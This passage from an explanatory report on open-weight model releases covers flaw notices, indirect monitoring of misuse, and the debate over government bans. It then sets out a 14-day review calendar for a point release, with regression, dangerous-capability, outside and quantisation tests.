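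The developer then publishes a notice that identifies the affected files by their hashes, describes the flaw and explains what users should do. If it can repair the flaw, it releases corrected weights under a new version number and marks the old ones as faulty. It should also contact people who have published popular modified copies. Tse and colleagues note that restrictions on a model's use do not reliably carry over when people upload modified versions, and a safety warning may get lost in the same way.

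The developer can't observe private use, but it can look for indirect signs of harm. Tse and colleagues suggest watching for abuse of similar hosted models, examining modified copies on public platforms and sharing warnings with other companies. These signs can reveal a type of misuse even if nobody can tell how common it is.

If the flaw is a dangerous capability, corrected weights help little, and the developer's best option is to warn people who can reduce the damage, such as the makers of software the model can attack. A government could also try to restrict the model. In Tech Policy Press, MacCarthy argues that an American ban could cover Hugging Face and the large cloud companies, which would make the model much less convenient to use. Critics reply that weights spread worldwide within minutes and that a ban would mainly stop legitimate users. A ban would probably deter casual users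 more than skilled attackers, and it would work better for a model that needs a rack of processors than for one that runs on a single machine.

### A 14-day calendar for a point release

The example calendar below is for a point release that keeps its predecessor's base model. It assumes that reviewers examined the new training data during training and that the developer has already chosen its tests, limits and outside testers.

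| Days | Check | Finding that stops the clock |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Freeze the files, record their hashes and list every change | The base model or its pretraining data has changed |
| 2–5 | Regression tests and a search for unexpected differences | A serious change that nobody can explain |
| 2–6 | Dangerous-capability tests on a copy without refusals | A score above the limit, or too close to it |
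| 2–9 | Outside tests, with hosted access and the weights | A serious fault, or too little access to finish an essential test |
| 6–7 | Tests of the quantised copies | New failures on the most dangerous requests |
| 7–12 | Monitored public use | A harmful pattern in conversations or complaints |
| 8–10 | Private upload, check of the downloaded files and trials by hosts | Hashes that do not match, or failed refusals or tool calls |
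| 13 | Decision | A missing result or an unanswered objection |
| 14 | Publication | |

The checks between the freeze and the decision would take 28 days if done one after another, but most of them can overlap, so they fit into 11. The outside tests take the longest, so testers should receive the files as soon as the developer has frozen them. Public use of the hosted model begins only on day 7, after the internal tests have shown that it is safe enough.

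A finding that pauses the review may require repeating only part of it. After correcting the chat template, the developer can repeat just the short tests, the file checks and the hosts' trials, but if the weights change, the review restarts from day 1. If the copy without refusals scores close to a limit, specialist training is needed, and it will probably take longer than the days remaining.

Two weeks would be too short to review a new base model or a large increase in dangerous capability. The schedule would also be hard for a small company without its own safety team, which might need to pay an outside group to do most of the work. Any company that uses such a schedule should avoid announcing a firm publication date before day 13, so that it can pause the review without breaking a promise.
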